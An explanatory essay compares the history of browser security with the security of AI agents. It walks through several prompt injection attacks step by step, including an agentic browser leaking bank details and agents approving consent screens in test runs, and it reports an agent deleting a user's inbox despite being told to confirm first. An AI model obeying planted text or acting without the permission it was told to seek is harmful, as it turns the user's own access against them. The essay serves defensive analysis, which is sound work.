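# What the history of browser security predicts for the security of AI agents

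## Browsers, AI agents and the comparison between them

A web browser is a program that downloads pages from other people's computers and displays them. Since the mid-1990s, many pages have included programs as well as text and pictures, so anyone who browses the web runs strangers' code. In early browsers, some of that code could do anything on the machine that the user could, and flaws in the browsers gave attackers the same access. Franziska Roesner, a computer scientist, recalled in a 2026 University of Washington news article that in the 1990s "just visiting a bad website could make you susceptible to a cyberattack". Browser makers spent the following decades fixing these weaknesses, and Roesner thinks people can now safely visit just about any site.

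AI agents pose a similar problem. An AI agent is a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, running in a loop with tools such as a browser, an email account or a command line. The agent reads material from strangers and acts with its user's permissions. Many security researchers have therefore compared today's agents with the browsers and personal computers of the 1990s. If the similarity is more than superficial, the history of browsers may show which defences agents will get, how long these will take and what will push companies to build them.

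### What a browser does with a page

When a user clicks a link, the browser sends a request to a server, the computer that holds the page. The server sends back HTML, which is text with markup for elements such as headings, links and images. According to web.dev's *How browsers work*, the document usually reaches the browser's rendering engine in pieces of 8 kilobytes. The engine parses it, working out which characters are markup and which are words to show. If the markup contains a script, a small program usually written in JavaScript, the browser runs it. A page can also contain frames, which are windows inside the page that show content from another site, including many advertisements.

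Web servers have no built-in way to tell which requests come from the same user, so a server can send the browser a cookie, a short piece of text that the browser stores and attaches to later requests to the same site. After a user enters a password, the site typically starts a logged-in session by setting a cookie with a long random value. The server then treats any request with that cookie as coming from the user until the cookie expires. For most of the web's history, browsers attached the cookie whether the request came from the user's click or from a script on somebody else's page, and much of web security is about who may trigger requests that carry it.

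### What an agent does in its loop

Definitions of "agent" used to vary a lot. The programmer Simon Willison had long avoided the word, but in *I think "agent" may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition* (2025) he settled on defining an agent as something that "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". At a conference that June, Willison had recorded a less flattering definition from Solomon Hykes, who called an agent a language model "wrecking its environment in a loop".

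The loop starts when the user types a request. Software around the model passes on the request, together with a list of available tools and whatever the agent has read so far. The model then produces either an answer or a call to one of the tools, for example to open a web page. The software carries out the call, adds the result to the text and runs the model again, until the model produces a final answer or something stops the loop. Each choice the model makes depends on all the text it has been given, including text written by strangers.

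An agentic browser is a web browser with an agent of this kind built in. Examples include ChatGPT Atlas, Perplexity's Comet and Google's Chrome with Gemini. In January 2026, the security firm Trail of Bits reported in *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* that current products automatically reuse the user's cookies for the agent's requests, so the agent is logged in wherever the user is.

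### One hostile page in 2004, another in 2026

Suppose someone in late 2004 is using Internet Explorer 6 on Windows XP and has not installed the latest patch, a vendor's fix for a known flaw.

1. The user follows a link and the browser fetches the page.
2. The page contains an exploit, an input built to make a flawed program do what the attacker wants. Where the browser expects a short name, the page has an extremely long one.
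3. The browser copies the name into a stretch of memory that is too small for it, without checking the length. The surplus overwrites whatever lies next to it, including a value that determines which instruction the processor runs next.
4. The processor goes where the altered value points, to bytes that arrived as part of the page, and runs them as code. Control passes to the attacker here.
5. The attacker's code has the browser's powers, which in 2004 were normally the user's own. On most home machines that meant an administrator's. The code installs a further program, and the user may notice nothing.

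Internet Explorer 6 had a flaw of this kind in its handling of frames, and Microsoft released a patch for it on 1 December 2004. In text/plain's *AI Injection Attacks*, Eric Lawrence, who works on browser security at Microsoft, traces the whole family of flaws to a basic design choice in ordinary computers, which keep code and data in the same memory.

The second case comes from *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy* (Roesner and Kohlbrenner, 2026). The same-origin policy is the browser rule that stops one site's scripts from reading another site's data.

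1. The user opens the attacker's page in an agentic browser.
2. The page loads another site in a frame, say a bank where the user has a logged-in session. The browser sends the bank's cookie, so the frame shows the user's own account. The attacker's scripts still cannot read it.
3. The user asks the agent to summarise the page.
4. The agent reads the page, the frame included, and also a passage in which the attacker asks for something extra to happen to the summary. The agent acts on that passage as if it were part of the user's request. Control passes to the attacker here.
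5. The agent types the summary, with the bank details in it, into a form on the attacker's page.
6. The form submits itself, and the details go to the attacker.

This is a prompt injection, an attack in which an agent follows instructions in text it was only meant to read. Willison coined the name in September 2022. Security researchers call the attack indirect when the text arrives through a page, an email or a file, as it does here. Roesner and Kohlbrenner carried out the whole sequence on ChatGPT Atlas in Agent Mode in early 2026, using their own test pages. The attack works only if the bank allows other sites to frame its pages and the browser sends the bank's cookies when it loads the frame. The attack can also work in reverse, with a hostile advertisement in a frame taking data from the page around it.

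Both victims did something ordinary, and in both cases material that should have been treated as data directed what the machine did. In the 2004 case, the attacker gets to run their own code, and the browser hardly matters after that. The attacker in the second case doesn't need to run any foreign code, because the agent does the reading and typing with tools and permissions it legitimately holds. Security engineers call such an agent a confused deputy, meaning a program with real authority that an outsider tricks into using that authority on the outsider's behalf. Lawrence applies the term to this situation.

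The two attacks also differ in how they can be fixed. The first depends on a missing length check, and once Microsoft added the check, the exploit stopped working on every patched machine. Step 4 of the second attack has no such line of code to correct. A vendor can make the agent somewhat less useful by stopping it from reading the frame or filling in the form, but it cannot list every sentence that might mislead the model. SC Media's *Sloppy AI defenses take cybersecurity back to the 1990s, researchers say* (2025) describes an example from the Black Hat security conference in August 2025, in which researchers from the firm Zenity got an agent built with Microsoft's Copilot Studio to email them customer records. Microsoft made those particular prompts stop working, but Zenity's co-founder, Michael Bargury, doubted that this had solved much, since an attacker can reword the request.

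The 2004 attack falls about a third of the way through the period that matters for the comparison.

| Year | Event |
|---|---|
| 1995 | Netscape introduces JavaScript and the same-origin policy |
| 1996 | Microsoft ships ActiveX controls in Internet Explorer 3 |
| 2002 | Bill Gates sends Microsoft staff the "Trustworthy Computing" memo |
| 2004 | Microsoft releases Windows XP Service Pack 2; Mozilla releases Firefox 1.0 |
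| 2008 | Google releases Chrome, with a sandbox and automatic updates |
| 2015 | Chrome drops support for old-style (NPAPI) plug-ins |
| 2018 | Chrome turns on Site Isolation for desktop users |
| 2020 | Adobe ends support for Flash Player |
| 2022 | Microsoft retires Internet Explorer 11 |

### Who makes the comparison

For agents in the browser, the comparison is hardly an analogy, since the program, the cookies and the websites are the same ones as before. With these agents, Trail of Bits wrote, "we're essentially starting the security journey over again". Its researchers attacked several agentic browsers, which they left unnamed because the vendors declined coordinated disclosure. They found the results functionally similar to two old attacks on websites: cross-site scripting, which runs an attacker's script as if it belonged to a trusted site, and cross-site request forgery, which makes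 a logged-in user's browser send a request the user never intended. Their main recommendation is to extend the same-origin policy to agents. Roesner likewise called agentic browsers "a big step back for browser security" in the University of Washington article. This version of the comparison is narrow, because an agent that works through a command line has no web pages to keep apart.

Other writers compare AI features to macros, small programs inside documents that automate tasks. For decades, attackers have used macros to run their own code when someone opens a spreadsheet. PromptArmor's *AI in Excel and Google Sheets* calls AI features in spreadsheets "the same risk class on a new substrate". PromptArmor sells protection against such attacks, but it gives a concrete example in which text hidden in an imported dataset led Claude for Excel to insert a formula that sent the user's financial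 figures to an outside server. The company also concedes that macro controls do not stop these attacks, because they look for active content and a malicious cell now holds only words.

The history of Office macros also suggests that fixes may come slowly. Macro viruses were spreading by 1995, but Microsoft announced only on 7 February 2022 that Office would block macros from the internet by default, according to Check Point Research's *The Death of "Please Enable Macros" and What it Means* (2022). Until then, users could enable them with one click.

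A third group discusses worms, which are programs that copy themselves from machine to machine. The Morris worm of 1988 spread through a large part of the early internet. Hooked on Mnemonics' *Agentic AI Security* lists the conditions that made this possible and finds most of them among agents: systems that trust one another, connections between them and the ability to execute what they receive. It says density is still missing, because too few people run connected agents such as OpenClaw, which enthusiasts install on their own computers.

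That gap may be smaller than it looks. An earlier research worm, "Morris II", spread through AI email assistants only in a controlled test, according to IBM's *Researchers develop malicious AI 'worm' targeting generative AI systems*. But in July 2026, *AI Worming through Word* (Willison, 2026) described an attack on a product in general use, Microsoft's Copilot for Word. Håkon Måløy found that hidden instructions in one document can lead Copilot to copy them into the next document, which can then spread them further. Microsoft had 144 days to work on a fix before publication, and no mitigation yet covers the full class of attack. Word is widely used, though Måløy's worm was a researcher's demonstration and still needs people to reuse infected documents with Copilot.

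### Resemblance and cause

When OpenAI launched Atlas in October 2025, its chief information security officer, Dane Stuckey, compared prompt injection with the computer viruses of the early 2000s and concluded that everyone needs to understand responsible use. Willison (2025), in *Dane Stuckey (OpenAI CISO) on prompt injection risks for ChatGPT Atlas*, drew a different lesson from the same precedent. Willison replied that average users never really learned to avoid viruses, and that the fight against them has gone much better on phones, where the operating system tightly restricts what any program can do. Stuckey's reading implies that companies should educate their users, while Willison's implies that they should restrict the software. Which approach is better depends on what made computers safer.

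A precedent from browsers therefore supports a prediction about agents only if its cause also applies to agents; resemblance alone is not enough. If browser security improved because of something that agents lack, the same improvement may come late or never for agents, even if the early attacks on both look alike.

In his 2025 essay on the blog Second Thoughts, *We're In the Windows 95 Era of AI Agent Security*, Steve Newman sees in AI agents the same flexibility that made Windows 95 hard to secure, and the same need to block attack techniques one at a time. Windows 95 let any program do anything to any data on the machine. Developers relied on that freedom, and removing it would have broken thousands of programs, so Microsoft and the antivirus companies had to block each technique separately. When antivirus programs began to look for files that had suddenly grown longer, the "Chernobyl"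 virus hid its code in unused gaps in the middle of files.

So far this would suggest a bad decade followed by a recovery, but Newman gives a reason to doubt the recovery. Windows recovered because Microsoft moved its customers to a different system, Windows NT. The principles behind such systems were "already a mature science" in 1995, so the hard part was migration. (NT had been on sale since 1993, which strengthens the point.) For AI, Newman writes, nobody knows a secure design even in principle, and the available techniques either restrict agents severely or only make attacks harder.

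*Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) argues that the software around a model should enforce its security policies even after an attacker has manipulated the model, just as an operating system enforces its boundaries whatever an untrusted user does. A mature science does exist for securing that software, so the Windows precedent may hold there. The paper gives no reason to expect that the model itself will become hard to deceive.

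## Signatures and permission prompts: ActiveX and agent add-ons

People extend AI agents with add-ons written by strangers, so the software around the model has to decide which add-ons to allow and what they can do. Browser makers faced the same problem in 1996, when Microsoft shipped ActiveX in Internet Explorer 3. ActiveX let a web page install and run a Windows program component, called a control, on the visitor's machine. Microsoft relied on a digital signature and a permission prompt to protect the machine from a stranger's control. Agent products now show their users similar prompts.

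### From web page to running program

The CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University collects and publishes reports of security flaws. According to CERT Coordination Center's *Results of the Security in ActiveX Workshop* (2000), a page with a control on it set off roughly these steps:

1. The page's markup gives a long identifier for the control and usually an address for downloading it.
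2. The browser looks up the identifier in the registry, the database where Windows keeps its settings. If the control is already installed, the browser goes straight to step 5.
3. Otherwise the browser downloads the control and checks its signature. A certificate from a company such as VeriSign ties the signature to a named publisher, and a fingerprint of the file reveals any change since signing.
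4. A window shows the publisher's name and asks whether to install the control.
5. The control runs as native code, meaning instructions that go directly to the processor, and it can do anything the user can do.

Microsoft called the signature system Authenticode. According to O'Reilly's *ActiveX and Authenticode*, it checked a control only on download, and the control had unrestricted access once installed.

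Java applets, the other well-known downloadable programs of those years, ran in a sandbox that kept them away from the user's files. In *How Does Java Security Stack Up?*, from their 1999 book *Securing Java*, Gary McGraw and Edward Felten pointed out that ActiveX placed no limits on a control once the user had approved it. A single hostile control could then rewrite the browser's security settings and let in every later attack. Even a leaky sandbox would probably also limit the damage from a bug in an honest program. But programmers were frustrated by how little an applet could do, and Java soon let signed applets run outside the sandbox.

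Microsoft's Paul Leach (1997) defended ActiveX's reliance on signatures in *Re: Active X exploit*, a post to the Bugtraq mailing list. He conceded that ActiveX had no sandbox, but argued that a signed control was still "more secure than what I buy at the store" because the signature ruled out tampering.

### Exploder, Quicken and the false Microsoft certificates

On 17 June 1996 Fred McLain, a programmer in the Seattle area, posted an ActiveX control called Exploder. It waited ten seconds, shut down Windows 95 and, on machines with the right power management, switched the computer off. In August he signed it with a personal certificate from VeriSign, after which it passed every Authenticode check.

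Microsoft replied that the system had worked. Its *What Is the Exploder Control and How Does It Relate to Authenticode?* (1996) grants that Authenticode does not look for bugs or bad intentions. Authenticode was meant to make publishers accountable. A user who disliked what Exploder did had proof of who published it and could take action against that person. Microsoft expected accountable publishers to produce better software.

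VeriSign revoked McLain's certificate after several weeks of argument. Internet Explorer 3.0 could not check whether a certificate had been revoked, so this did little for its users. Microsoft added the check in version 3.0.1. O'Reilly reports that critics of ActiveX thought the episode proved much less than Microsoft claimed, because McLain had been open about the control and its effect was impossible to miss. A less noticeable control could have copied files for months and erased the evidence of where it came from, leaving no basis for holding anyone accountable.

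In January 1997, the Chaos Computer Club, a group of hackers from Hamburg, demonstrated a malicious ActiveX control on German television. It searched the visitor's computer for Quicken, a popular personal finance program, and added a transfer to Quicken's queue of pending payments. The control did not need to steal the bank's codes, because the extra transfer went through the next time the user typed them in to send the queue.

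Wingfield (1997) noted in *ActiveX used as hacking tool* that this control had no signature. Microsoft's Cornelius Willis said the lesson was that "you cannot take candy from strangers", and the company announced a campaign to educate users. American Banker's *Internet Banking Hits Another Security Snag* said the control was downloaded without the user's knowledge. According to Microsoft, that was possible only at the lowest of three security levels. The default level refused unsigned code, and the middle level prompted the user first. But Wingfield thought users could easily accept an unsigned control if the warning window had made them lazy or frustrated. A safeguard that people switch off because it annoys them is weaker than its default setting suggests.

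Accountability also requires the signature to identify the right person. On 29 and 30 January 2001, VeriSign issued two certificates in the name "Microsoft Corporation" to someone posing as a Microsoft employee. A program signed with either certificate would still have triggered the installation prompt, but the prompt would have named Microsoft as the publisher. Even a security-conscious user might then agree to the installation, according to Microsoft's *Erroneous VeriSign-Issued Digital Certificates Pose Spoofing Hazard* (2001).

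VeriSign revoked the two certificates, but again the revocation failed to reach browsers. VeriSign had left out the address of the list of revoked certificates, which each certificate should have contained. Microsoft had to write an update for every version of Windows since 1995 to put a copy of the list on each machine. Anyone without the update had to open the certificate and check its date of issue. When Microsoft published its bulletin, neither company knew who had bought the certificates, even though the certificates were meant to identify publishers.

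### Trusted controls in the wrong hands

All these cases involve a hostile publisher. The twenty experts CERT brought together in Pittsburgh in August 2000, including people from Microsoft and the National Security Agency, were more worried about honest publishers. They found that very few overtly malicious controls existed, and that Authenticode protected against those about as well as one could reasonably expect. They saw a larger danger in attackers using a legitimate control in ways its author had never intended. A signature shows where a control came from, but it is not evidence that the author is competent or even well-meaning.

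Signatures could make this worse. After a company fixed a flaw in a signed control, an attacker could still offer visitors the old version, and its signature would still be valid. The experts thought users should ideally decide based on what a program can do. With ActiveX, users had to rely on a control's presumed source and could not restrict its powers from outside.

*A Comparison between Java and ActiveX Security* (Hopwood, 1997) gives an earlier example, IntraApp, a control that a small software company wrote for internal company networks. It showed a list of programs on a web page and ran whichever one the user picked. The page chose the configuration file that supplied the list. An attacker could therefore put the signed control on their own page and supply a list in which a button with a harmless icon and caption ran a hostile program. Microsoft's gallery of controls offered a working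 demonstration version for several months. IntraApp had no bug to patch, because it was "insecure despite working exactly as designed".

Microsoft provided two flags as a safeguard against such reuse. By marking a control "safe for initialization", its author asserted that no starting values supplied by a page could make it do harm. By marking it "safe for scripting", the author asserted the same about any commands from a page's script, in any order. The browser accepted both claims without checking them. IntraApp carried the first flag, and at least one version also carried the second.

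If a control was too dangerous to keep, Microsoft or an administrator could set its "kill bit", a registry entry that stopped Internet Explorer from loading it regardless of other settings, even if somebody reinstalled it. But each kill bit blocked only one control, was set only after someone had found the problem, and had to reach each machine. Windows Update, itself an ActiveX control, was one way to distribute the entries.

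In a 2008 CERT paper, *Vulnerability Detection in ActiveX Controls through Automated Fuzz Testing*, Dormann and Plakosh used a tool called Dranzer to try to find out how often developers were wrong about their controls' flags. They downloaded 5,956 controls, using lists of installed controls that people with browser trouble had posted on help forums, and installed them on an isolated virtual machine. Dranzer then fed the controls that a web page could reach malformed input, such as the number −1 or a string of ten thousand x's where a control expected a short text.

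| Result | Controls |
|---|---|
| Downloaded | 5,956 |
| Marked safe for scripting, initialization or both | 3,097 |
| Of those, crashed in at least one test | 705 |
| Of those, crashed in a way likely to be exploitable | 284 |

About one in eleven of the controls marked safe therefore had a flaw that probably let a web page take over the machine, and Dranzer tested only for the simplest kinds of flaw. The sample isn't random, and people who ask for help with their browsers may have worse software than most. But Dranzer could not detect the IntraApp problem. It listed the functions a control exposed to web pages, and a person had to work out whether any were dangerous, because a function's name may not reveal what it does.

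Three years earlier, Larry Seltzer (2005) had argued in *The Lame Blame of ActiveX*, published in the trade magazine eWeek, that the technology's bad reputation was undeserved. Seltzer guessed that of perhaps hundreds of important flaws in Internet Explorer, ten or fewer were related to ActiveX. He argued that the serious flaws were ordinary programming errors in the browser, which Firefox had too. He saw installing a control as no different from downloading and running a program, except that ActiveX showed the user a signature first.

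Seltzer was partly right, since the attack of late 2004 described earlier used a flaw in the browser's own handling of frames. But he also wrote that there was no evidence of many controls wrongly marked as safe, and the Dranzer tests later provided some. Attackers had also used such controls before 2005. Dormann and Plakosh mention scriptlet.typelib, a Microsoft control that was marked as safe and that the KAK virus exploited widely. *IE Exploit Attacks Another Piece of ActiveX* (Vaughan-Nichols, 2004), also published by eWeek, reported an attack in July 2004 on a component of Windows itself. A control is also not quite the same as a downloaded program, because any later page could call it once it was installed. And many users never made the choice that Seltzer thought protected them, because controls came with their new computers. Smith, a researcher quoted in Computerworld, called these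 controls "accidental Trojans" and had found about a thousand on one Toshiba laptop.

### Nineteen years to removal

Microsoft first left ActiveX out of a browser in 2015, when it introduced Edge, nineteen years after introducing ActiveX. Microsoft's *A break from the past, part 2* (2015) gives security as one of several reasons, along with speed, reliability and simpler code. Internet Explorer stayed in Windows 10 for old applications, as gHacks' *Microsoft reveals what Edge won't support* noted, and Microsoft did not retire the browser's last version until 2022.

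Other browsers had their own plug-ins, which used NPAPI, an interface that dated from Netscape. In September 2013 Google announced that Chrome would phase them out. Chromium Blog's *Saying Goodbye to Our Old Friend NPAPI* (2013) says that plug-ins had brought video and sound to the web, but that their 1990s design had become a leading cause of crashes and security incidents. By November 2014 Chrome blocked them unless the user allowed them for a particular site. Chromium Blog's *The Final Countdown for NPAPI* (2014) reports that over thirteen months the monthly launch rate fell from 9.1% to 0.1% for Google Earth and from 8.9% to 3.7% for Java. Silverlight, Microsoft's video plug-in, was still at 11%. Google kept an override for businesses until September 2015, when Chrome 45 was scheduled to remove support permanently.

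Java was on that list too, even though it had had a sandbox from the start. The plug-ins could be removed because web pages could by then do most of what they had done. TechSpot reported that Microsoft said it was dropping Silverlight from Edge because HTML5, the newer version of the language in which web pages are written, now included secure ways of playing video. The dangers of ActiveX had been public since 1996, but it was removed only when users no longer had much to lose.

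### Connectors and skills

The two main kinds of agent add-on are Model Context Protocol (MCP) servers and skills. MCP, which Anthropic published in 2024, is a common way to connect an agent to outside tools. An MCP server is a program that offers a list of tools, each described in ordinary language, and the model reads the descriptions to decide which tool to call. A skill is a package of written instructions for some kind of task, often with scripts that the agent can run. People share both through public repositories.

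The agent OpenClaw has a repository of this kind, called ClawHub. In early 2026 Jamieson O'Reilly, founder of the security firm DVULN, showed in an experiment there how easily an attacker could reach users through a downloadable skill, according to Krebs on Security (2026). A hostile skill can do a lot of damage because OpenClaw is most useful when it has access to its owner's whole digital life. James Wilson, an editor at the security programme Risky Business, told Krebs on Security that far too many people install OpenClaw on their personal devices with nothing to contain it. A skill installed this way has about the same powers as an ActiveX control.

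A signature on a skill, like one on an ActiveX control, would only identify the publisher, reveal tampering and give a marketplace something to revoke. An attack on the coding assistant Cline in January 2026 shows the limits of this. Cline's developers had set up an AI model to sort problem reports, which anyone with a GitHub account could file. An attacker hid an instruction in the title of a report, then exploited several other weaknesses to get a malicious package into Cline's nightly release, which went out as an official update. Thousands of systems ended up with an OpenClaw agent that their owners had not asked for and that had full access to the machine. Because the package passed through Cline's own release process, a signature proving that the update came from Cline would not have protected anybody.

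The CERT experts judged that the misuse of legitimate controls was the larger danger, and this is probably even more true of agents. An attacker who wanted to misuse IntraApp through a web page had to name that control and know how it took its settings. An attacker who can get an agent to read a piece of text can describe the goal and let the model choose the tool. Every tool then has to be safe under any sequence of calls, which is what "safe for scripting" promised. A tool for sending email cannot meet that standard and still be useful.

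Agent add-ons will also be harder to test than ActiveX controls. Dranzer could detect a failure because the control crashed, but an agent that follows an instruction it shouldn't keeps running normally. Skills are easier to inspect than compiled controls because anyone can read their instructions, but a harmful instruction may look reasonable.

The withdrawal of ActiveX is the part of its history least likely to be repeated soon with agents. Browser makers could drop plug-ins once web pages had a restricted way to play video. But broad access is often what people want from an agent, and no restricted substitute can yet do the same tasks.

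### Who answers the prompt

If a user cannot judge an add-on in advance, the agent can at least ask for permission before it acts. Experts came out of the ActiveX years with a low opinion of such prompts. Given a choice between dancing pigs and security, Felten used to say, "users will pick dancing pigs every time". O'Reilly described users so annoyed by signature alerts that they might set their security level to "low" to stop them. The CERT experts added that even a user who reads a prompt carefully cannot always tell which answer is safe. Seltzer remembered a Sun employee who demonstrated Exploder at a conference by hitting the Enter key so fast that the audience hardly saw the warnings. Seltzer told the story as an example of dishonesty, but it also shows how easily a user can get past a prompt.

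These observations come from experienced people, but none of them measured how often users agreed without reading. The browser asked for permission when it was about to install an ActiveX control, while an agent may need permission many times in a single task. If repeated prompts make people less careful, this should happen faster with agents.

An agent can also act without asking, even when the user has told it to ask first. In February 2026 Summer Yue, who directs safety and alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, told OpenClaw to confirm before acting. It began deleting her inbox anyway, and she had to run to the computer to stop it. Her instruction was part of the model's input, and nothing outside the model blocked the deletions until she approved them.

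An agent that uses a browser can press the approval button itself. Md Imran Hossen tested this in June 2026 in *The Agent Clicks Approve*. Many online services show a consent screen before they let a third party's program into a user's account, and they assume that the account holder will read it and click. Hossen built a small set of test websites and ran agents on them using Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.5. In one scenario, the user asked only for a summary of a page. The page contained a two-sentence note, written like a routine workplace message, that described an access request on another site as a required first step. In the other scenario, the user asked the agent to finish any pending setup work, and the note supplied an address where the service would send the account's future billing events.

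Without a defence, the agents completed the unauthorised action in all 73 runs. With a harmless note in the same place, they did not attempt it in any of 92 runs. The consent screen showed a code containing the word "privileged", and one version also asked the reader to review the details before approving. Neither made any difference.

Hossen then tried two defences. The first was an instruction to the model that only the user's task could authorise an approval. The second was a check at the service that refused any request that didn't match what the user's task had named. The figures below are for Claude Haiku 4.5 and the consent screen. The "labelled" pages contained hints about who was who, such as code marking the note as untrusted.

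| Defence | Attacks completed, plain pages | Attacks completed, labelled pages | Legitimate approvals completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Instruction to the model | 7 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Check at the service | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

Testing only on labelled pages would have made the instruction look like a strong defence. The check did not make the agents harder to fool. Across both scenarios, they still sent the forbidden request in all 70 runs, often more than once, but the service refused all 103 requests.

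The samples are small, and the main tests used a single note for each scenario. The test sites never asked for a password or a second confirmation, as many real services would. Results varied with the model and the wording. On the labelled pages, an older OpenAI model, GPT-5.4, approved the request in 4 of 10 runs, and in none when the note was vaguer and in small print. The rate of 73 out of 73 should therefore not be taken as typical of agents in general. The finding that the check held while the agents kept trying is more reliable, because it does not depend on how easily the model is fooled.

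This check comes close to what the CERT experts wanted in 2000, a decision based on what the software is about to do rather than on who wrote it. To apply it, the service must detect that an agent is acting and receive the user's authorisation through a channel that no web page can write to. If a user asks for "any pending setup tasks" without naming an address, the service would refuse even a legitimate one, and the user would have to ask again more precisely.

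Users can still undo the protection by approving a blocked request themselves. In 49 of the 53 runs where the service blocked an access request, the agent's final report listed approving it as a next step for the user, usually in the attacker's words. The user would then see a genuine consent screen for a request their own assistant had recommended approving. Hossen did not test how many people would approve it.

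## Incidents: drive-by downloads and attacks on agents

In a drive-by download, a web page exploits the browser or a plug-in to install malicious software without triggering a permission prompt, so the user has no chance to refuse. These attacks grew into an industry after 2004. They are the closest precedent for attacks on an agent that reads hostile text on an ordinary page.

Many people believe browsers became safer because companies responded once attacks got bad enough, and they expect the same to happen with agents. Something like this did happen at Microsoft between 2001 and 2004, but most of the attacks that changed the company's behaviour were not the ones that made criminals rich.

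### How a page infected its visitors

*All Your iFRAMEs Point to Us*, a 2008 study by Provos, Mavrommatis and colleagues at Google and Johns Hopkins University, outlines a typical drive-by download in five steps.

1. The attacker gets some markup onto a page that people already visit, for example by breaking into the web server through outdated forum software or by placing an advertisement. The markup is often a frame zero pixels in size, which nobody can see.
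2. The visitor's browser loads the frame. A chain of servers then redirects the browser from one to the next, which makes the attack harder to trace.
3. The last server checks what software the visitor has. In 2007 Securelist, the research site of the antivirus company Kaspersky, described servers with one set of exploits for Internet Explorer and another for Firefox. Visitors with rarer browsers got a page that tried to trick them instead.
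4. The exploit takes control of the browser or plug-in, as in the 2004 attack described earlier.
5. The exploit downloads programs from another server and starts them. Google's researchers counted eight on average and sixty in the worst case.

The website's owner could be innocent. Provos and colleagues traced an infection that began on the website of a Dutch radio station. The site showed a banner from a German advertising company. The banner's script redirected the visitor's browser to an American company, which redirected it to one in the Netherlands. Two redirects later, a server in Austria attacked the browser. The first companies in the chain probably knew nothing about the attack, but each redirect let one more party decide what appeared on the station's page.

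### Counting the pages

In 2005 researchers at Microsoft built a system to find such pages automatically. The system, described in *Automated Web Patrol with Strider HoneyMonkeys* (Wang, Beck and colleagues, 2006), ran Internet Explorer 6 inside virtual machines, which are simulated computers that can be discarded after an infection. A small program opened each page and waited about two minutes without clicking on anything, so any new program file outside the browser's own folders meant that the page had broken in. The method could therefore detect attacks that nobody had seen before.

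Of the 16,190 suspicious addresses the team started with, 207 (1.28%) infected an unpatched machine. Following the redirects raised the total to 752 pages on 288 sites. How many of these pages could infect a machine depended heavily on how up to date it was.

| Windows XP installation, May and June 2005 | Pages that could infect it |
|---|---|
| Service Pack 1, no later patches | 688 |
| Service Pack 2, no later patches | 204 |
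| Service Pack 2, patched to early 2005 | 17 |
| Service Pack 2, fully patched | 0 |

Few of the sites kept up with newly discovered flaws. Wang and colleagues thought that most attackers preferred old, reliable exploits because new ones took effort and gained few extra victims. The count in the last row rose above zero in early July, when the system found a page that exploited a flaw Microsoft had not yet patched. Within five days, 26 of the 752 pages were using the same flaw, and 25 of those sent their visitors to a single site.

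The team also tested the million pages that a search engine's users clicked on most. Of these, 710 attacked the browser, including eleven of the ten thousand most popular pages.

A University of Washington crawl offers evidence on the value of permission prompts. *A Crawler-based Study of Spyware on the Web* (Moshchuk, Bragin and colleagues, 2006) tested 45,000 pages with two versions of the same unpatched browser, one that agreed to every security prompt and one that refused them all.

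| Crawl of 45,000 pages | Infected a browser that agreed | Infected a browser that refused |
|---|---|---|
| May 2005 | 2,675 (5.9%) | 690 (1.5%) |
| October 2005, same pages | 1,548 (3.4%) | 37 (0.1%) |
| October 2005, new pages | 186 (0.4%) | 92 (0.2%) |

In May, refusing every prompt would have prevented about three quarters of the infections, though one page in 67 would still have infected the user. By October, some of the hostile sites had disappeared and others had stopped attacking. The improvement cannot be due to a safer browser, because the researchers used the same old browser in both months. The totals also depend on very few sites. The 2,675 pages in May belonged to 46 domains, and more than half of those pages were on sites for pirated software.

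Google could search far more widely because it already had copies of most of the web. For *The Ghost In The Browser* (2007), Provos, McNamee and colleagues filtered several billion pages for suspicious features and opened about 4.5 million of them in virtual machines. About 450,000 launched a drive-by download. That rate of one in ten shows that the filter worked well, but it is a poor estimate of the rate across the whole web because the pages were selected for being suspicious.

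The same study identified four ways an exploit could get onto somebody else's page: a break-in at the web server, a user's post, an advertisement, and a widget (a ready-made component supplied by another company). One free visitor counter worked harmlessly from 2002 until sometime in 2006, when it began attacking everyone who opened a page that used it.

Attackers can use all four routes against agents, and users' posts have become more dangerous. A forum could protect its visitors' browsers by removing scripts and frames from comments, but that wouldn't protect their agents, because an attack on an agent can be written in ordinary sentences.

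The 2008 study covered January to October 2007 and found about 3.4 million malicious pages on some 180,000 sites. About 1.3% of Google searches returned at least one such page. Advertisements accounted for 2% of the sites that led to infections, but for 12% when the researchers weighted each site by how often it appeared in search results, because advertisers choose popular sites. Avoiding disreputable sites was little help because, although adult pages were the most likely to be malicious, most malicious pages were of other kinds.

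About 6,000 of the million most frequent search results belonged to sites that Google had caught attacking visitors at some point in those ten months. This figure isn't comparable with Microsoft's 710 in a million, because Microsoft counted individual attacking pages and Google counted every page on a site where it had found an attack. None of these studies shows how many people were infected, because the researchers deliberately used unpatched browsers and didn't know who had visited the pages. Securelist quoted figures from the security company ScanSafe that suggest the damage was considerable. In the third quarter of 2008, 74% of the malware ScanSafe saw came from visits to compromised websites.

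### A trade in infected computers

By 2012 attackers who couldn't write an exploit could buy or rent an exploit kit, a package of exploits that checked each visitor's software and chose one that would work on it. In *Manufacturing Compromise*, Grier, Ballard and colleagues (2012) studied 77,000 malicious addresses and, on machines cut off from the internet, ran more than 10,000 of the programs that such pages installed. Of the sites where infections began, 47% led to an exploit kit, including 28% that led to Blackhole, the most popular kit.

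Specialists divided the work. Blackhole's author rented out servers with the kit already installed, for $50 to $500 depending on the rental period. Others supplied the visitors, including one service that paid website owners between $0.80 and $3.00 for every thousand visits they sent. The customer only had to provide the program to install on victims' computers. Screenshots of Blackhole's control panel showed that 9 to 14% of visits ended in an infection. At those rates, the visits needed to infect one computer cost about 0.6 to 3.3 cents.

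An attacker could make money from the same infected computer in many ways, such as sending spam, stealing banking passwords, generating false clicks on advertisements, selling the user a useless antivirus program or selling access to the machine. Polychronakis, Mavrommatis and Provos found in *Ghost turns Zombie* that malware also copied the address books of infected machines into huge databases of email addresses.

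Heavy pressure from defenders did not stop the trade. Grier and colleagues found that the domains hosting the exploits lasted a median of 2.5 hours, and that attackers moved on to new ones. The profits also paid for better attacks. According to Krebs on Security's *Crimeware Author Funds Exploit Buying Spree* (2013), Blackhole's author earned so much from rentals that he began buying exploits from others for a second, more expensive kit.

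### What changed Microsoft

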